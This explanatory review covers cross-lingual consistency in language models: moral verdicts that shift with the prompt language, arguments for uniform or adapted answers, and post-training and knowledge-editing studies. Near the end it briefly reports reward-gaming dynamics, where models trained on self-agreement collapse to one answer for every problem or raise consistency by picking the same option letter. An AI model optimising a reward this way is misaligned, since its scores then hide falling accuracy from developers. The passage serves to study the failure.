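Farid and colleagues found that the models' stated reasoning varied less across languages than their verdicts did. They had Llama-3.3-70B label which ethical theories appeared in the explanations of Qwen3.5-27B, the best model overall. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences for everyone's well-being, came first in five of the six languages, with 38% to 56% of the total weight. In Hindi, deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules, came first with 38%.

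The prompts probably produced part of this similarity. The instructions for the ETHICS questions named the theory to apply, so the model received the same guidance in every language. One Hindi prompt, for example, told it to act as an expert in utilitarian ethics. The comparison is also uneven because the reasoning comes from one model, while the disagreement figures combine results from 13 models.

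One of the published examples shows that replies can reach similar verdicts for different reasons. The question was whether someone had a good excuse for no longer exercising with a trainer who was taking a break because of overwork. The Arabic reply rejected the excuse, while the Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish replies accepted it. The Chinese and English replies mentioned the trainer's overwork or need for rest, but the Russian reply's reason was that the break might mean the trainer was ineffective.

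### What is known about the layers

Neither Li and colleagues nor Farid and colleagues examined hidden states, so their results show that verdicts change with the language but not where in the model the change arises. Any claim that failures of recall or conversion cause the change is an inference from experiments on facts.

Conversion failure is a particularly poor explanation for these changes in verdict. Li and colleagues asked for the letter Y or N in both languages, and Farid and colleagues asked for a digit, so the final verdict needed no translation, though a conversion error could still affect the written reasoning before it. Recall also works differently here, because the dilemma supplies the facts and the model has to weigh them.

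A few studies have looked for moral judgments or values in models' layers. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) used a Jacobian lens, which resembles the logit lens but estimates the effect of later layers instead of ignoring them. In Llama and Qwen models, the gap between a favourable and an unfavourable judgment reached half its final size at 60% to 90% of the model's depth. In a model with 32 layers, that would be roughly layers 19 to 29. The gap formed late in Gemma models, and only at the output in Gemma-2B.

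Those layers overlap with the ones where hidden states for different languages begin to separate in experiments on factual questions. The language could therefore influence a verdict as the verdict forms, but the overlap alone does not show that it does. The result also does not show whether verdicts form at the same depth in Hindi as in English.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of languages in *Same Values, Different Languages?*. They wrote 14,400 dilemmas about 12 values from a Chinese framework, such as harmony, equality and the rule of law, and translated them from Chinese into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish. Each dilemma offers a choice between upholding a value and sacrificing it, usually for short-term or personal gain.

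Xu and colleagues measured how strongly four models supported the first kind of action. Mistral-7B scored 64 in Chinese, 80 in Japanese, 88 in English and 91 in Russian. Qwen2.5-32B varied much less, scoring between 87 and 92 in the same four languages.

For each value, Xu and colleagues then built a steering vector from the difference between the average hidden states for the two kinds of action, and added it at the layers where the two averages were furthest apart. Vectors computed from Chinese text also increased support for the values in the other five languages. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) had called it an open question whether moral steering vectors extracted from English would work in other languages, and this result answers a version of that question for vectors extracted from Chinese.

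This is evidence that some value-related directions are shared across languages, even though the models' scores differ. But a direction that can change an answer is not necessarily the one the model normally uses, as Srivastav's experiments with the language direction showed. The rejected action usually serves short-term or personal gain, so the vectors may capture a general contrast between selfish and unselfish behavior rather than 12 separate values. The method for choosing layers also favors layers with longer hidden states, so it is weak evidence about where values form.

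Two studies of cultural questions found more influence from the language of the prompt. *Language over Content* (2025) concluded that models rely heavily on language-specific circuits when they process cultural knowledge. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* decoded intermediate layers in three models and found that, as the hidden states approached their final form, the answers moved towards the culture stereotypically associated with the prompt's language. The questions were about everyday life, not right and wrong, so the results show only that a similar process is possible for moral verdicts.

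### The case for one answer and the case for adaptation

Whether a change of verdict is a fault depends partly on what the language of a question reveals about the person asking. This debate is more developed in medicine than in moral philosophy. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2026) reviews the arguments on both sides.

A medical question should arguably get the same answer in every language, because the evidence about a disease or a drug does not depend on the patient's language. Different answers can also do harm. Bui and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4o and Qwen3 underestimated the severity of depression when prompted in Chinese, compared with English. Language is also an unreliable indicator of a person's circumstances. A question in Spanish might come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Mexico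 or a patient in Buenos Aires, where resources and clinical norms differ.

The case for adaptation is that good medical advice can depend on local practice. US guidelines for deciding who needs osteoporosis treatment combine bone density with a risk calculator that has about 10 variables. Guidelines in German-speaking countries draw on the same international research but use a calculator with about 50 variables in addition to bone density, age and gender.

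A single standard can also penalize good local advice. Bui and colleagues describe an evaluation of a chatbot that gave Indian women information about reproductive health. The chatbot lost points because its dietary guidance did not match a list of fish sold in the US and its breastfeeding advice left out US federal law.

Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the US to choose between the two positions. Averaged over the countries, 61% of language-technology researchers, 54% of medical professionals and 19% of anthropologists preferred one answer for all languages. Among medical professionals, the share was 65% in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the US.

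The survey offered only two options, so it can't show for which kinds of question people want a model to adapt its answers. Bui and colleagues point out that an explanation of how a drug works should be the same in every language, while screening recommendations may differ. They know of no benchmark that separates the two, and no study that tests which approach gives users better outcomes.

Researchers disagree in the same way about values. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared the cultural values that models expressed in English and Chinese and found that most did not differ significantly. The paper calls this consistency potentially concerning, because the models may be giving everyone answers that fit a single cultural profile, and it treats the few differences as normal.

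### Adapting the question instead of the answer

Lee and colleagues object that a translated dilemma keeps its original setting, so a Korean reader may get a story about Thanksgiving or the US restaurant chain Wendy's. For their benchmark, MCLASH, they used Qwen3-32B to adapt 345 English situations to the places where people speak Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. In a Korean version, for example, the technology companies Naver or Kakao could replace Amazon. Native speakers reviewed and corrected the adaptations. Lee and colleagues discarded situations that made no sense in a given culture, which left 1,852 across the six languages, including English.

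Each situation comes with descriptions of characters and their values, and the model must say whether an action is acceptable from a character's point of view. In one example, a fire chief let off-duty firefighters keep the wood from trees they had cut down. The model must say whether punishing the chief is acceptable to a character who values ethical conduct in public service but also believes in forgiving honest mistakes. The correct answer is "ambiguous" because these values conflict.

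In this design, the character's stated values determine the answer, even when the setting differs between languages. A wrong answer in Hindi is therefore a failure to apply those values rather than an adaptation to Indian norms, a distinction that other benchmarks blur.

The failures were common. Qwen3-8B's average F1 (out of 100) was 68.6 in English, Chinese and Spanish, but 52.8 in Korean, Hindi and Malay. Some of the gap may come from the adaptations, since Qwen3-32B probably writes less reliably in the last three languages. The adaptations also make the stories differ between languages, so MCLASH is less suitable for measuring whether a model gives the same verdict on the same dilemma.

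### Whether current differences look like adaptation

If a model adapts its moral verdicts to the community that speaks the language of the question, its verdicts should match Chinese judgments best when the question is in Chinese. CMoralEval allows a rough test because its labels come from Chinese annotators. Farid and colleagues tested 13 models, and the average F1 was about 0.46 in Chinese, 0.51 in Russian and 0.52 in English, so asking in Chinese did not bring the verdicts closer to the Chinese labels. But all three scores are near the level of guessing, so the test could easily have missed adaptation.

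Farid and colleagues also compared the models' choices on UniMoral with the moral values of the human annotators. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of the values significantly predicted the choices, and care was not a significant predictor in any of the six languages. With 194 items per language, the study could have missed modest relationships, but it provides little evidence that the models follow local values.

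A model's explanation can make a changed verdict look like cultural adaptation. In one of the Reddit posts used by Li and colleagues, a woman objected when her sister and brother-in-law, who were staying with her, showered together. She was in the wrong according to the English reply, but the Chinese reply sided with her, partly on the grounds that sharing a bath can be awkward in Chinese family culture. Nothing in the story suggests that the family is Chinese, so there was no basis for applying that norm to them.

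An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that this influence is hard to turn off. They told three models to answer in Chinese but apply the moral standards they would use in English. The number of verdicts that differed from the English ones fell by only 12% to 33% compared with the ordinary Chinese instruction. The experiment used 30 stories, so these percentages are uncertain.

The argument for adaptation is weakest when the prompt states who the user is. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies* gives the example of a British user who asks about literature and gets Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish. Stating the user's nationality raised agreement (average kappa) across eight languages only slightly, from 0.58 to 0.62 in Gemma-2-27B, from 0.41 to 0.42 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.31 to 0.32 in Qwen2.5-3B. When nationality was stated, the user's culture was the same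 in every language, so adapting to the user can't justify the disagreements that remained.

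## Training a model to agree with itself across languages

A developer who considers disagreement between languages a fault can try to remove it with post-training. Post-training changes the weights of a model that has finished pretraining, so unlike word-wise translation, it doesn't require a new model. The methods in this section differ mainly in which answer they train the model to give across languages.

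### English, the majority or the whole distribution

Suppose a model answers "Ottawa" in English and "Toronto" in Hindi. The simplest way to make the answers agree is to trust the English one. A method called MAPO translates the English answer into Hindi and pairs it with the model's own Hindi answer. It then uses direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the translated answer more likely relative to the model's own. If the English answer is wrong, this trains the model to repeat the error in Hindi.

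In *CALM*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) sample a model's answers in several languages and treat the most common one as the preferred answer, whichever language it came from. They then use that answer as training data, which changes the model, whereas voting over samples alone does not. In their tests, the majority answer was only slightly more accurate than answers in a single language.

A third option is to use the whole distribution of answers instead of a single winner. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, do this for mathematics problems. The model translates each English question into the other languages and writes 32 solutions per language. If $\hat p_k(y)$ is the share of solutions in language $k$ that end in the answer $y$, and there are $L$ languages, the reward for a solution ending in $y$ is

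$$R(y) = \log \hat q(y), \qquad \hat q(y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\hat p_k(y)$$

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the rewards of solutions to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The team also tried two other targets for $\hat q$, the English distribution alone and the distribution in the prompt's language.

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12. The model gives 12 in 80% of its English solutions and 40% of its Hindi ones, and 15 in the rest. The pooled distribution is 60% for 12 and 40% for 15. The table shows the reward for a Hindi solution under each target.

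| Target | Reward for 12 | Reward for 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi solutions only | −0.92 | −0.51 |
| English solutions only | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| Both languages pooled | −0.51 | −0.92 |

If the Hindi solutions were their own target, training would reinforce the wrong answer. Pooling them with the English solutions reverses this because the English ones outweigh the Hindi ones. But the formula does not include the right answer. If only 30% of the English solutions and 10% of the Hindi ones gave 12, the pooled rewards would be −1.61 for 12 and −0.22 for 15, and training would push both languages towards 15. Once every solution gave 15, the reward would be $\log 1 = 0$, the highest possible value, just as it would be if every solution were right.

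### Gains without answer labels

Elhady and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 1,000 English questions without giving them the answers. Average accuracy on MGSM, the set of translated school problems, rose from 33.1% to 40.9% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 44.2% to 59.3% for the one with 7 billion, and from 55.2% to 76.9% for the one with 14 billion. Agreement between languages rose steadily during training, while the model's answers became less varied.

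The 7B model gained 4.6 points with the prompt's own language as the target, 15.4 with the pooled distribution and 16.8 with English. English was by far the model's strongest language, so pooling it with weaker ones added noise. The 1.5B model did slightly better with the pooled target.

Some of the improvement may come from the model learning to write its answers in a form the grading program can read, rather than from better mathematics. The 7B model's starting accuracy in Chinese was 49.2%, but *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.6% for the same model on Chinese versions of problems from GSM8K, the collection MGSM comes from. A difference that large suggests that the prompts or the extraction of answers lowered the first figure. After training, the 7B model's accuracy in Swahili fell from 19.8% to 17.6%.

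### Meeting in the middle

The method of Liu, Qi and colleagues, direct consistency optimization (DCO), works on the probabilities a model gives to a fixed list of candidate answers. For English and Hindi, it trains the model towards

$$p^*_{en}(y) \propto p_{en}(y)\,p_{hi}(y)^{\beta}, \qquad p^*_{hi}(y) \propto p_{hi}(y)\,p_{en}(y)^{1/\beta}$$

where $p_{en}$ and $p_{hi}$ are the probabilities before training and $\beta$ sets how far each language moves. With $\beta = 1$, both languages end up with the same distribution. In the example above, the products are $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$ for 12 and $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$ for 15, so both languages would give 12 a probability of 73%. Hindi gains 33 points and English loses 7.

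This can improve accuracy because a confident answer counts for more in the product than an uncertain one. In Qwen2.5-14B, the distribution over the options was much more spread out on questions the model got wrong (average entropy 0.98) than on those it got right (0.41). The team calculated that a model matching the ideal distribution exactly would score 77.0% on the exam-style test MMMLU, compared with 72.5% for the original model in English.

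The compromise can also favour the wrong answer. With $\beta = 10$, Hindi hardly changes, while English shifts even further towards 15 than Hindi. The probability of 12 falls from 80% to about 6% in English and rises only to 43% in Hindi, so both languages now rank 15, the wrong answer, first. In an experiment with English and Swahili, too, the setting that produced the most consistency reduced accuracy the most. When English had to follow Swahili, RankC, which measures how alike the answer rankings are, rose from 49.4% to 59.5%, but English accuracy fell by 11.7 points and Swahili accuracy hardly changed. When Swahili had to follow English, RankC rose only to 56.6%, but Swahili accuracy improved by 4.2 points and English accuracy held steady.

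### PolyFact

*Improving Cross-Lingual Factual Recall via Consistency-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolyFact, a dataset that tests factual recall, which mathematics problems do not. The researchers generated about 100,000 four-option questions in 12 languages from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and kept 58,807 after quality checks.

In one check, a program that always chose the option most often correct in other questions scored 69.97% without using a language model. This shortcut worked in every language, so a model that learned it would have looked knowledgeable and consistent. After the team replaced the wrong options, the program scored 29.15%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

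The reinforcement learning used GRPO with a different reward from that of Elhady and colleagues. The model answers each question in all 12 languages and receives 1 point for each correct answer, 0 for a wrong option and −0.5 for a reply that is not among the options. It gets one extra point if all 12 answers are correct. Twelve of the 13 possible points therefore reward accuracy, and giving the same wrong answer in every language earns nothing.

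The main alternative was supervised fine-tuning on the correct options, with an added penalty for differences between the languages' answer distributions. The team also tried CM-Align, which uses English answers as the reference, and continued pretraining on 235.5 million tokens of parallel text. The table gives average accuracy over PolyFact's 12 languages. For OLMo-2-7B, it also gives average accuracy over six of those languages (English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese) on KLAR, where the model must write the answer itself.

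| Training | PolyFact, OLMo-2-7B | PolyFact, Qwen-2.5-7B | KLAR, OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 51.2% | 27.3% |
| Continued pretraining | 44.4% | 46.7% | 18.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.4% | 57.9% | 28.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 46.8% | 56.0% | 35.0% |
| CM-Align | 47.0% | 53.9% | 39.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning did best on the kind of question it was trained on, but its advantage disappeared when the model had to answer without options. Reinforcement learning generalized better, and it also raised Qwen's KLAR accuracy in Korean, which was not a training language, from 24.7% to 48.1%. These results replace those in the paper's first version, where reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning on PolyFact too.

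OLMo's accuracy stayed close to guessing in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Bengali after every kind of training. In Bengali, its accuracy was 26.1% both before and after reinforcement learning. Rewarding correct answers helped mainly in languages where the model could already answer some of the questions.

### Did conversion improve?

Von Rad and colleagues used the logit lens to look for changes in OLMo's layers. In a Spanish example, the original model ranked "London" highly in the late layers but never raised "Londres" far enough to output it. After reinforcement learning, "Londres" overtook "London" near the final layer. A Chinese example showed the same change. Both examples are consistent with training having repaired the conversion of answers into the target language.

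But the two examples do not show how often this happened, and the team's analysis of errors suggests that it was not the main effect. The original model often replied with random numbers, the word "what" or a mixture of languages, and most of the improvement came from fewer replies of this kind. In languages with the Latin script, training caused nearly as many new cases of answering in English as it fixed. Many of these involved proper names, perhaps because Wikidata often gives names in their English form even in other languages. (The analysis may describe models from the first version, since it reports a fall in Russian accuracy that the revised results do not show.)

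Training also changed which attention heads mattered most to each language. In the original OLMo, up to half of these heads were in the first layer. That share fell to about 40% after supervised fine-tuning and 20% after reinforcement learning, which spread the heads over roughly the first ten layers. Supervised fine-tuning did more than reinforcement learning to make languages rely on the same heads. The overlap between German and French rose from 25% to 90%, yet the model's free-form recall barely improved. Von Rad and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements are correlational, and the results give little reason to think that sharing more components gives a model better access to facts.

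### The same tests for every method

Each of these teams chose its own models and tests. In September 2026, Qi, Wang and colleagues compared three families of methods using the same procedure: changing hidden states while the model runs, training on preferred answers, and matching distributions with DCO. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-4B and Aya-Expanse-8B. The table shows how Gemma's results changed, in percentage points, after training on all languages together. XCSQA is a multiple-choice test of common sense, and BMLAMA tests factual knowledge with written answers.

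| Method and target | BMLAMA: RankC / accuracy | MMMLU: RankC / accuracy | XCSQA: RankC / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM, majority answer | +0.2 / +0.3 | +1.1 / −0.3 | +0.5 / −0.4 |
| MAPO, English answer | +2.1 / +1.8 | +5.3 / −2.4 | +0.9 / −1.5 |
| DCO, matched distributions | +20.4 / +19.6 | +11.6 / +0.8 | +15.8 / +5.8 |

DCO raised consistency by at least 7 points for every model and dataset. CALM also raised it every time, but never by more than 2.4 points. DCO had an advantage because it trains a model to give candidate answers similar probabilities across languages, and RankC, the consistency measure, compares the rankings of those candidates. On BMLAMA, accuracy rose almost as much as consistency. On MMMLU, Gemma became far more consistent but hardly more accurate.

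Poor labels probably hurt CALM's performance. With more languages in the vote, including some the models were weak in, the majority answer was correct only 39% to 60% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

The gains also depended on the format of the questions. Training on BMLAMA had almost no effect on MMMLU, but when the training data was XCSQA, which like MMMLU asks for an option letter, DCO raised MMMLU consistency by 4 to 7 points. The format may also explain a result from Liu, Qi and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-14B on 390 high-school microeconomics questions and saw its accuracy on college mathematics in languages other than English rise by 12.4 points. The microeconomics questions are unlikely to have taught the model college mathematics. More plausibly, it learned to make better use of the answer options or of knowledge it already had.

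INCLINE, the method that changes hidden states, did worst. When the team fitted it to BMLAMA and tested Aya on MMMLU, RankC rose by 26.5 points while accuracy fell by 27.2, to about the level of guessing. The model had begun to choose the same option letter for nearly every question. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Fair Fact-Checking* that such methods can fail because a transformation like INCLINE's can stretch or flatten the hidden states and so lose information. Their own method allows only a rotation and a shift, which preserve that information.

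On 1,500 true or false claims in eight languages, this method closed an average of 75% of the gap between English and the other languages across eight models. An unconstrained transformation fitted to the same data did worse than making no change. The share of claims that a model judged correctly in English but wrongly in another language fell from 15.7% to 12.3%. This drop is a better sign of improved access to knowledge than agreement alone, which also counts claims that a model misjudges in both languages.

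### Questions whose answer depends on place

Training for agreement could also erase differences that should exist. Qi, Wang and colleagues tested this on GEOMLAMA, which asks about local customs and geography, such as the time of day when people normally shower. After the models were trained on general questions, their accuracy on GEOMLAMA did not consistently decline. For Qwen2.5, the team looked separately at questions whose right answers differ between English and Chinese or between English and Persian, and found that accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points.

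Results were less reassuring on open-ended questions about everyday life from a dataset called BLEND. The team removed country names so that the models had to infer the place from the language and context. After training on XCSQA, Gemma's accuracy outside English fell by 4.3 points, but most changes were under one point.

All the training questions had the same right answer in every language. A simple classifier could tell them apart from place-dependent questions, from either their wording or the models' hidden states, which may be why the training had so little effect on the place-dependent ones. The results do not show what would happen if a developer trained for agreement on place-dependent questions or moral dilemmas. Liu, Qi and colleagues warn that enforcing consistency too strongly could erase legitimate cultural variation.

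### Agreement after it has been a target

Consistency scores can rise even when a model loses about as many correct answers between languages as it did before. *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026) reports how a model answered cybersecurity questions in English and Korean before and after training on mixed-language tasks. The share it got right in both languages rose from 15.1% to 34.8%, which the paper presents as evidence of a bridge between the languages. The share it got right only in English barely changed, from 28.2% to 27.1%. Positive transfer, the share of correct English answers that were also correct in Korean, therefore rose from 35% to 56% mainly because the model had learned to answer more questions. The accuracy gap between the languages grew from 15 to 20 points.

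Longer training can harm a model that is rewarded for matching its own majority answer. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes runs, not specifically multilingual ones, in which the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. In the extreme case, the model gave the same answer to every problem. A change that pushes all answers in one direction earns reward on every problem at once, whereas learning to solve one problem earns reward only on that problem. Elhady and colleagues did not report such a collapse, but their training sometimes became unstable when they sampled more varied solutions.

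These papers measured answers, and in a few cases hidden states or attention heads. What follows about agreement as evidence is an inference from how the rewards work. Imagine a model that stores the capital of Canada separately for English and Hindi, with "Ottawa" in one place and "Toronto" in the other. Training could make the answers match by changing the Hindi entry and leaving the two stores separate. It could also make the Hindi question reach the English entry. Both changes would earn the same reward, and a test on the trained questions could not tell them apart. The reward used by Elhady and colleagues also ignores the reasoning before the final answer, so the model could reach the same number by different routes. (*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) treats agreement in answers and agreement in written reasoning as separate measurements for this reason.)

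Researchers can check whether accuracy on factual questions rose along with agreement, but many moral dilemmas have no accepted answer to check against. A model could learn to give its English verdict in every language, or to call almost everything permissible, and either strategy would raise its raw agreement. Correcting for chance agreement would expose the second strategy but not the first. Agreement between moral verdicts is therefore more informative in a version of the model that was not trained for consistency. A researcher who does not know whether the developer trained for consistency cannot tell how much of the agreement came from that training.

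## What agreement across languages says about a single underlying judgment

Suppose a model gives the same verdict on a dilemma in English, Hindi and Chinese, and its middle-layer hidden states are similar for all three versions. Even so, the model may not hold a single judgment that it expresses in three languages. If it did, one internal state or set of weights would produce the verdict in every language, and changing it would change all the answers together.

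A model's answers could agree across languages without coming from a single underlying judgment. The model may store a separate copy of its knowledge for each language, and the copies may match because the training texts did. It may have a default answer, such as "permissible", that it gives in every language largely regardless of the case. It may also reach the same verdict by different reasoning in each language, so that a small change to the dilemma would make the answers diverge.

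Similar middle layers don't rule out these possibilities, because the verdict may depend on only a small part of the hidden state. Separate copies are also plausible. When Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English with different token IDs, it learned both but transferred almost no facts between them.

### Changing a fact in one language

One way to look for separate copies of a fact is to change it in one language and ask about it in another. Ifergan and colleagues did this to measure consistency and sharing separately. They built CLIKE, a set of about 35,000 facts in 13 languages and seven scripts, with three wordings of each type of question. In each language, they picked 500 facts that a model knew and edited its weights to make it give a false but plausible answer. For example, an edit might make the model answer "Paris" when asked in English where Alan Turing was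 born.

For consistency, they used the directed share described earlier: of the facts a model knows in one language, the share it also knows in the other. Their measure of sharing, for an edit in language $a$ and a question in language $b$, is

$$SR(a,b) = \frac{|E_{a\to b}|}{|E_{a\to a}|}$$

$E_{a\to b}$ is the set of facts for which an edit in $a$ makes the model give the new, false answer in $b$. $SR$ measures how often an edit carries over. Little else would make the model give that particular false answer in the second language, so a transferred edit is fairly specific evidence of sharing.

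In BLOOM-7B, consistency between languages with different scripts averaged 36%, but only 8.4% of edits carried over from one language to the other. In Mistral-7B, the figures for languages with the same script were 54.7% and 37.6%. The two measures are not directly comparable, because the edits include facts the model never knew in the second language. Even if every edit that carried over concerned a fact the model knew in both languages, only about 23% of edits to such facts would have carried over in BLOOM (8.4 divided by 36), compared with about 69% in Mistral.

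The two measures could also rank language pairs in opposite orders. Consistency was higher between Cyrillic and Latin-script languages than among the Cyrillic ones, but edits carried over more often among the Cyrillic ones. One likely reason is that the models recalled far more facts in Latin-script languages. A fact that a model can recall in Russian is then likely to be one it can also recall in English, whether or not both languages share the same stored fact.

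Training Mistral further on Hebrew and English did little to make edits carry over between the two languages. Afterward, 10% of edits made in Hebrew carried over to English, and 6% of those made in English carried over to Hebrew.

The six models in this study had 7 billion parameters and are now several generations old. In *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) found a similar separation between Chinese and English in four models, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. They inserted 1,000 false facts at once, on subjects such as Chinese history and literature. The table gives the scores for the new answers in Llama-3-8B after it was edited with a method called MEMIT.

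| Language of the edits | Score in Chinese | Score in English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63.2% | 19.6% |
| English | 44.4% | 75.5% |
| Both | 63.2% | 72.7% |

The 44.4% probably doesn't show substantial transfer from English to Chinese. The scoring compares tokens, so an answer can earn credit for a partial match. PMET, another editing method, scored 42% to 43% in Chinese and about 20% in English whichever language the team edited. This suggests that PMET changed very little and that a model gets these scores without a successful edit. Compared with that baseline, almost nothing carried over in either direction.

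### Why a failed edit proves less than a successful one

An edit made in one language can fail to carry over to another even if both languages use the same stored fact. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) works out what an English edit does in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B when the question is asked in another language.

The methods they studied treat part of a layer as a lookup table. A pattern that identifies the subject acts as the key, and the layer returns a value that leads to the answer. An English edit attaches a change $r_1$ to the English key. A Hindi question has a somewhat different key, so the change takes effect there only at a strength $\alpha$. If an edit made directly in Hindi would have written the change $r_2$, the English edit misses it by

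$$g = r_2 - \alpha r_1$$

The edit can therefore fail because $\alpha$ is small or because $r_1$ and $r_2$ point in different directions. Verma and colleagues trained Llama to make its internal states more alike across languages, then repeated the English edits with the ROME method. In the table, an edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one.

| Language of the question | Strength $\alpha$, before | Strength $\alpha$, after | Successful edits, before | Successful edits, after |
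|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 | 0.86 | 72.6% | 61.2% |
| Hindi | 0.03 | 0.62 | 49.6% | 50.2% |
| Urdu | 0.02 | 0.52 | 46.7% | 59.2% |
| Chinese | 0.09 | 0.58 | 33.6% | 39.5% |

The edits carried over to the other languages much more strongly, but success rose clearly only in Urdu and Chinese, and it fell in German. The change was still in the wrong direction, and most of $r_2$ remained at right angles to $r_1$. This is further evidence that similar internal states do not guarantee shared behaviour.

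The difference in direction does not show that the model stores the facts separately for each language. Each edit has to make words in its own language more likely, so the English and Hindi edits would probably differ even if both languages drew on one stored fact. Verma and colleagues point out that the layer an edit changes need not be the layer where the fact is stored, and they say their results do not rule out shared representations. An edit might override the English answer without changing a shared fact.

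ROME was also unreliable in this setting. Before the alignment training, its English edits succeeded 50.8% of the time in English, less often than in German. AlphaEdit, a newer method, gave a more regular pattern, with success rates of 97% in English, 90% in German and 54% to 59% in the other three languages.

Successful transfer is better evidence of sharing, though names complicate it too. "Alan Turing" is spelled the same in English and Italian, so an edit that links those tokens to "Paris" could affect both languages even if the model had stored his birthplace separately for each. This may explain some of the advantage that Ifergan and colleagues found for languages with the same script.

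These methods also need a named subject and a short answer. A dilemma has many relevant details, and the verdict depends on how they combine, so the editing results apply to moral judgments only by analogy.

### The same answer with different written reasons

Matching answers can also come with different explanations. *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, from October 2026, compares the step-by-step reasoning that models write in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. The study tested six models: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-OSS-120B and two sizes of Qwen3. They were given 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, which cover exam questions, university science and yes-or-no questions that require common sense. The main analysis includes only pairs of replies in which both answers were correct.

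It uses three measures. Structural similarity, $S$, runs from 0 to 1 and records how well each step in one reply matches some step in the other. The order score, $\tau$, runs from −1 to 1 and records whether matching steps come in the same order. Holistic similarity, $H$, is the cosine between the embeddings of the two complete replies. For $S$ and $\tau$, the team first rescaled the similarity $c$ between two sentences:

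$$\tilde c = \frac{c - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the average similarity between sentences from unrelated problems in the two languages, and the ceiling is close to the highest similarity between a sentence and its translation.

Across the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, $H$ was between 0.77 and 0.86, $S$ between 0.50 and 0.63, and $\tau$ between 0.31 and 0.47. Replies that looked similar as a whole often differed in their steps. Of the pairs in the top quarter for $H$, 52% to 67% were outside the top quarter for $S$, compared with the 75% expected if the two measures were unrelated.

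Human readers noticed the differences that $S$ measures. Bilingual annotators rated whether the reasoning was equivalent in 60 English–Chinese and 60 English–Spanish pairs from Claude Opus 4.6. Their ratings correlated with $S$ at 0.37 and 0.44, but hardly at all with $H$ (−0.07 and 0.03).

Much of the divergence does not come from the change of language, however. As a control, the team reworded questions in English and compared each model's replies to the two versions, using GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2. The two English replies were more alike than replies in different languages for 272 of 337 questions, but the average gain in $S$ was only 0.09. Since these models scored between 0.50 and 0.59 across languages, two English replies would probably score about 0.6 to 0.7. Changing the language therefore accounts for roughly a fifth of the gap between the cross-language scores and a perfect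 score, by this estimate.

Different steps can also be harmless, because many problems can be solved correctly in more than one way. Still, low similarity can help a reviewer decide which agreements to check. Among the English–Chinese and English–Spanish pairs, 225 shared a wrong answer and 11,176 shared the right one. The quarter of pairs with the lowest $S$ contained 44% of the shared errors, mainly because both errors and low scores were more common on hard questions.

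Written reasoning is distinct from the internal computation, and the study does not claim otherwise. A model could use one internal judgment in both languages but justify it differently in each, or write matching justifications for verdicts it reached separately. The benchmarks contain no moral dilemmas, though replies to dilemmas can differ in the same way, as in the earlier example about the overworked trainer.

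### Agreement expected from a default answer

In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) took English statements such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced the subject with its name in another language, and compared the model's predictions. As a baseline, they removed the subject, and with it the information that should determine the answer, so the model could give only its default. In their layer-by-layer comparisons, predictions for statements with an Arabic or Tamil name agreed with those for the English originals about as little as predictions for statements with no name. They conclude that similar representations may be necessary for consistency but are not sufficient.

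For moral verdicts, a common default can produce high agreement. Suppose a model answers "permissible" to 80% of dilemmas in English and 80% in Hindi, and its verdicts in the two languages are otherwise unrelated. Both will be "permissible" on 64% of dilemmas and "not permissible" on 4%, so they will agree 68% of the time. If the observed agreement is 76%, Cohen's kappa, the version of chance correction for two sets of answers, is

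$$\kappa = \frac{0.76 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.25$$

The verdicts agree 8 percentage points more often than chance would predict, which is only a quarter of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. With 100 dilemmas, a difference of that size could be luck, because the standard error of the chance figure is 4.7 points. With 500 dilemmas, the standard error is 2.1 points, and the same difference would be hard to dismiss.

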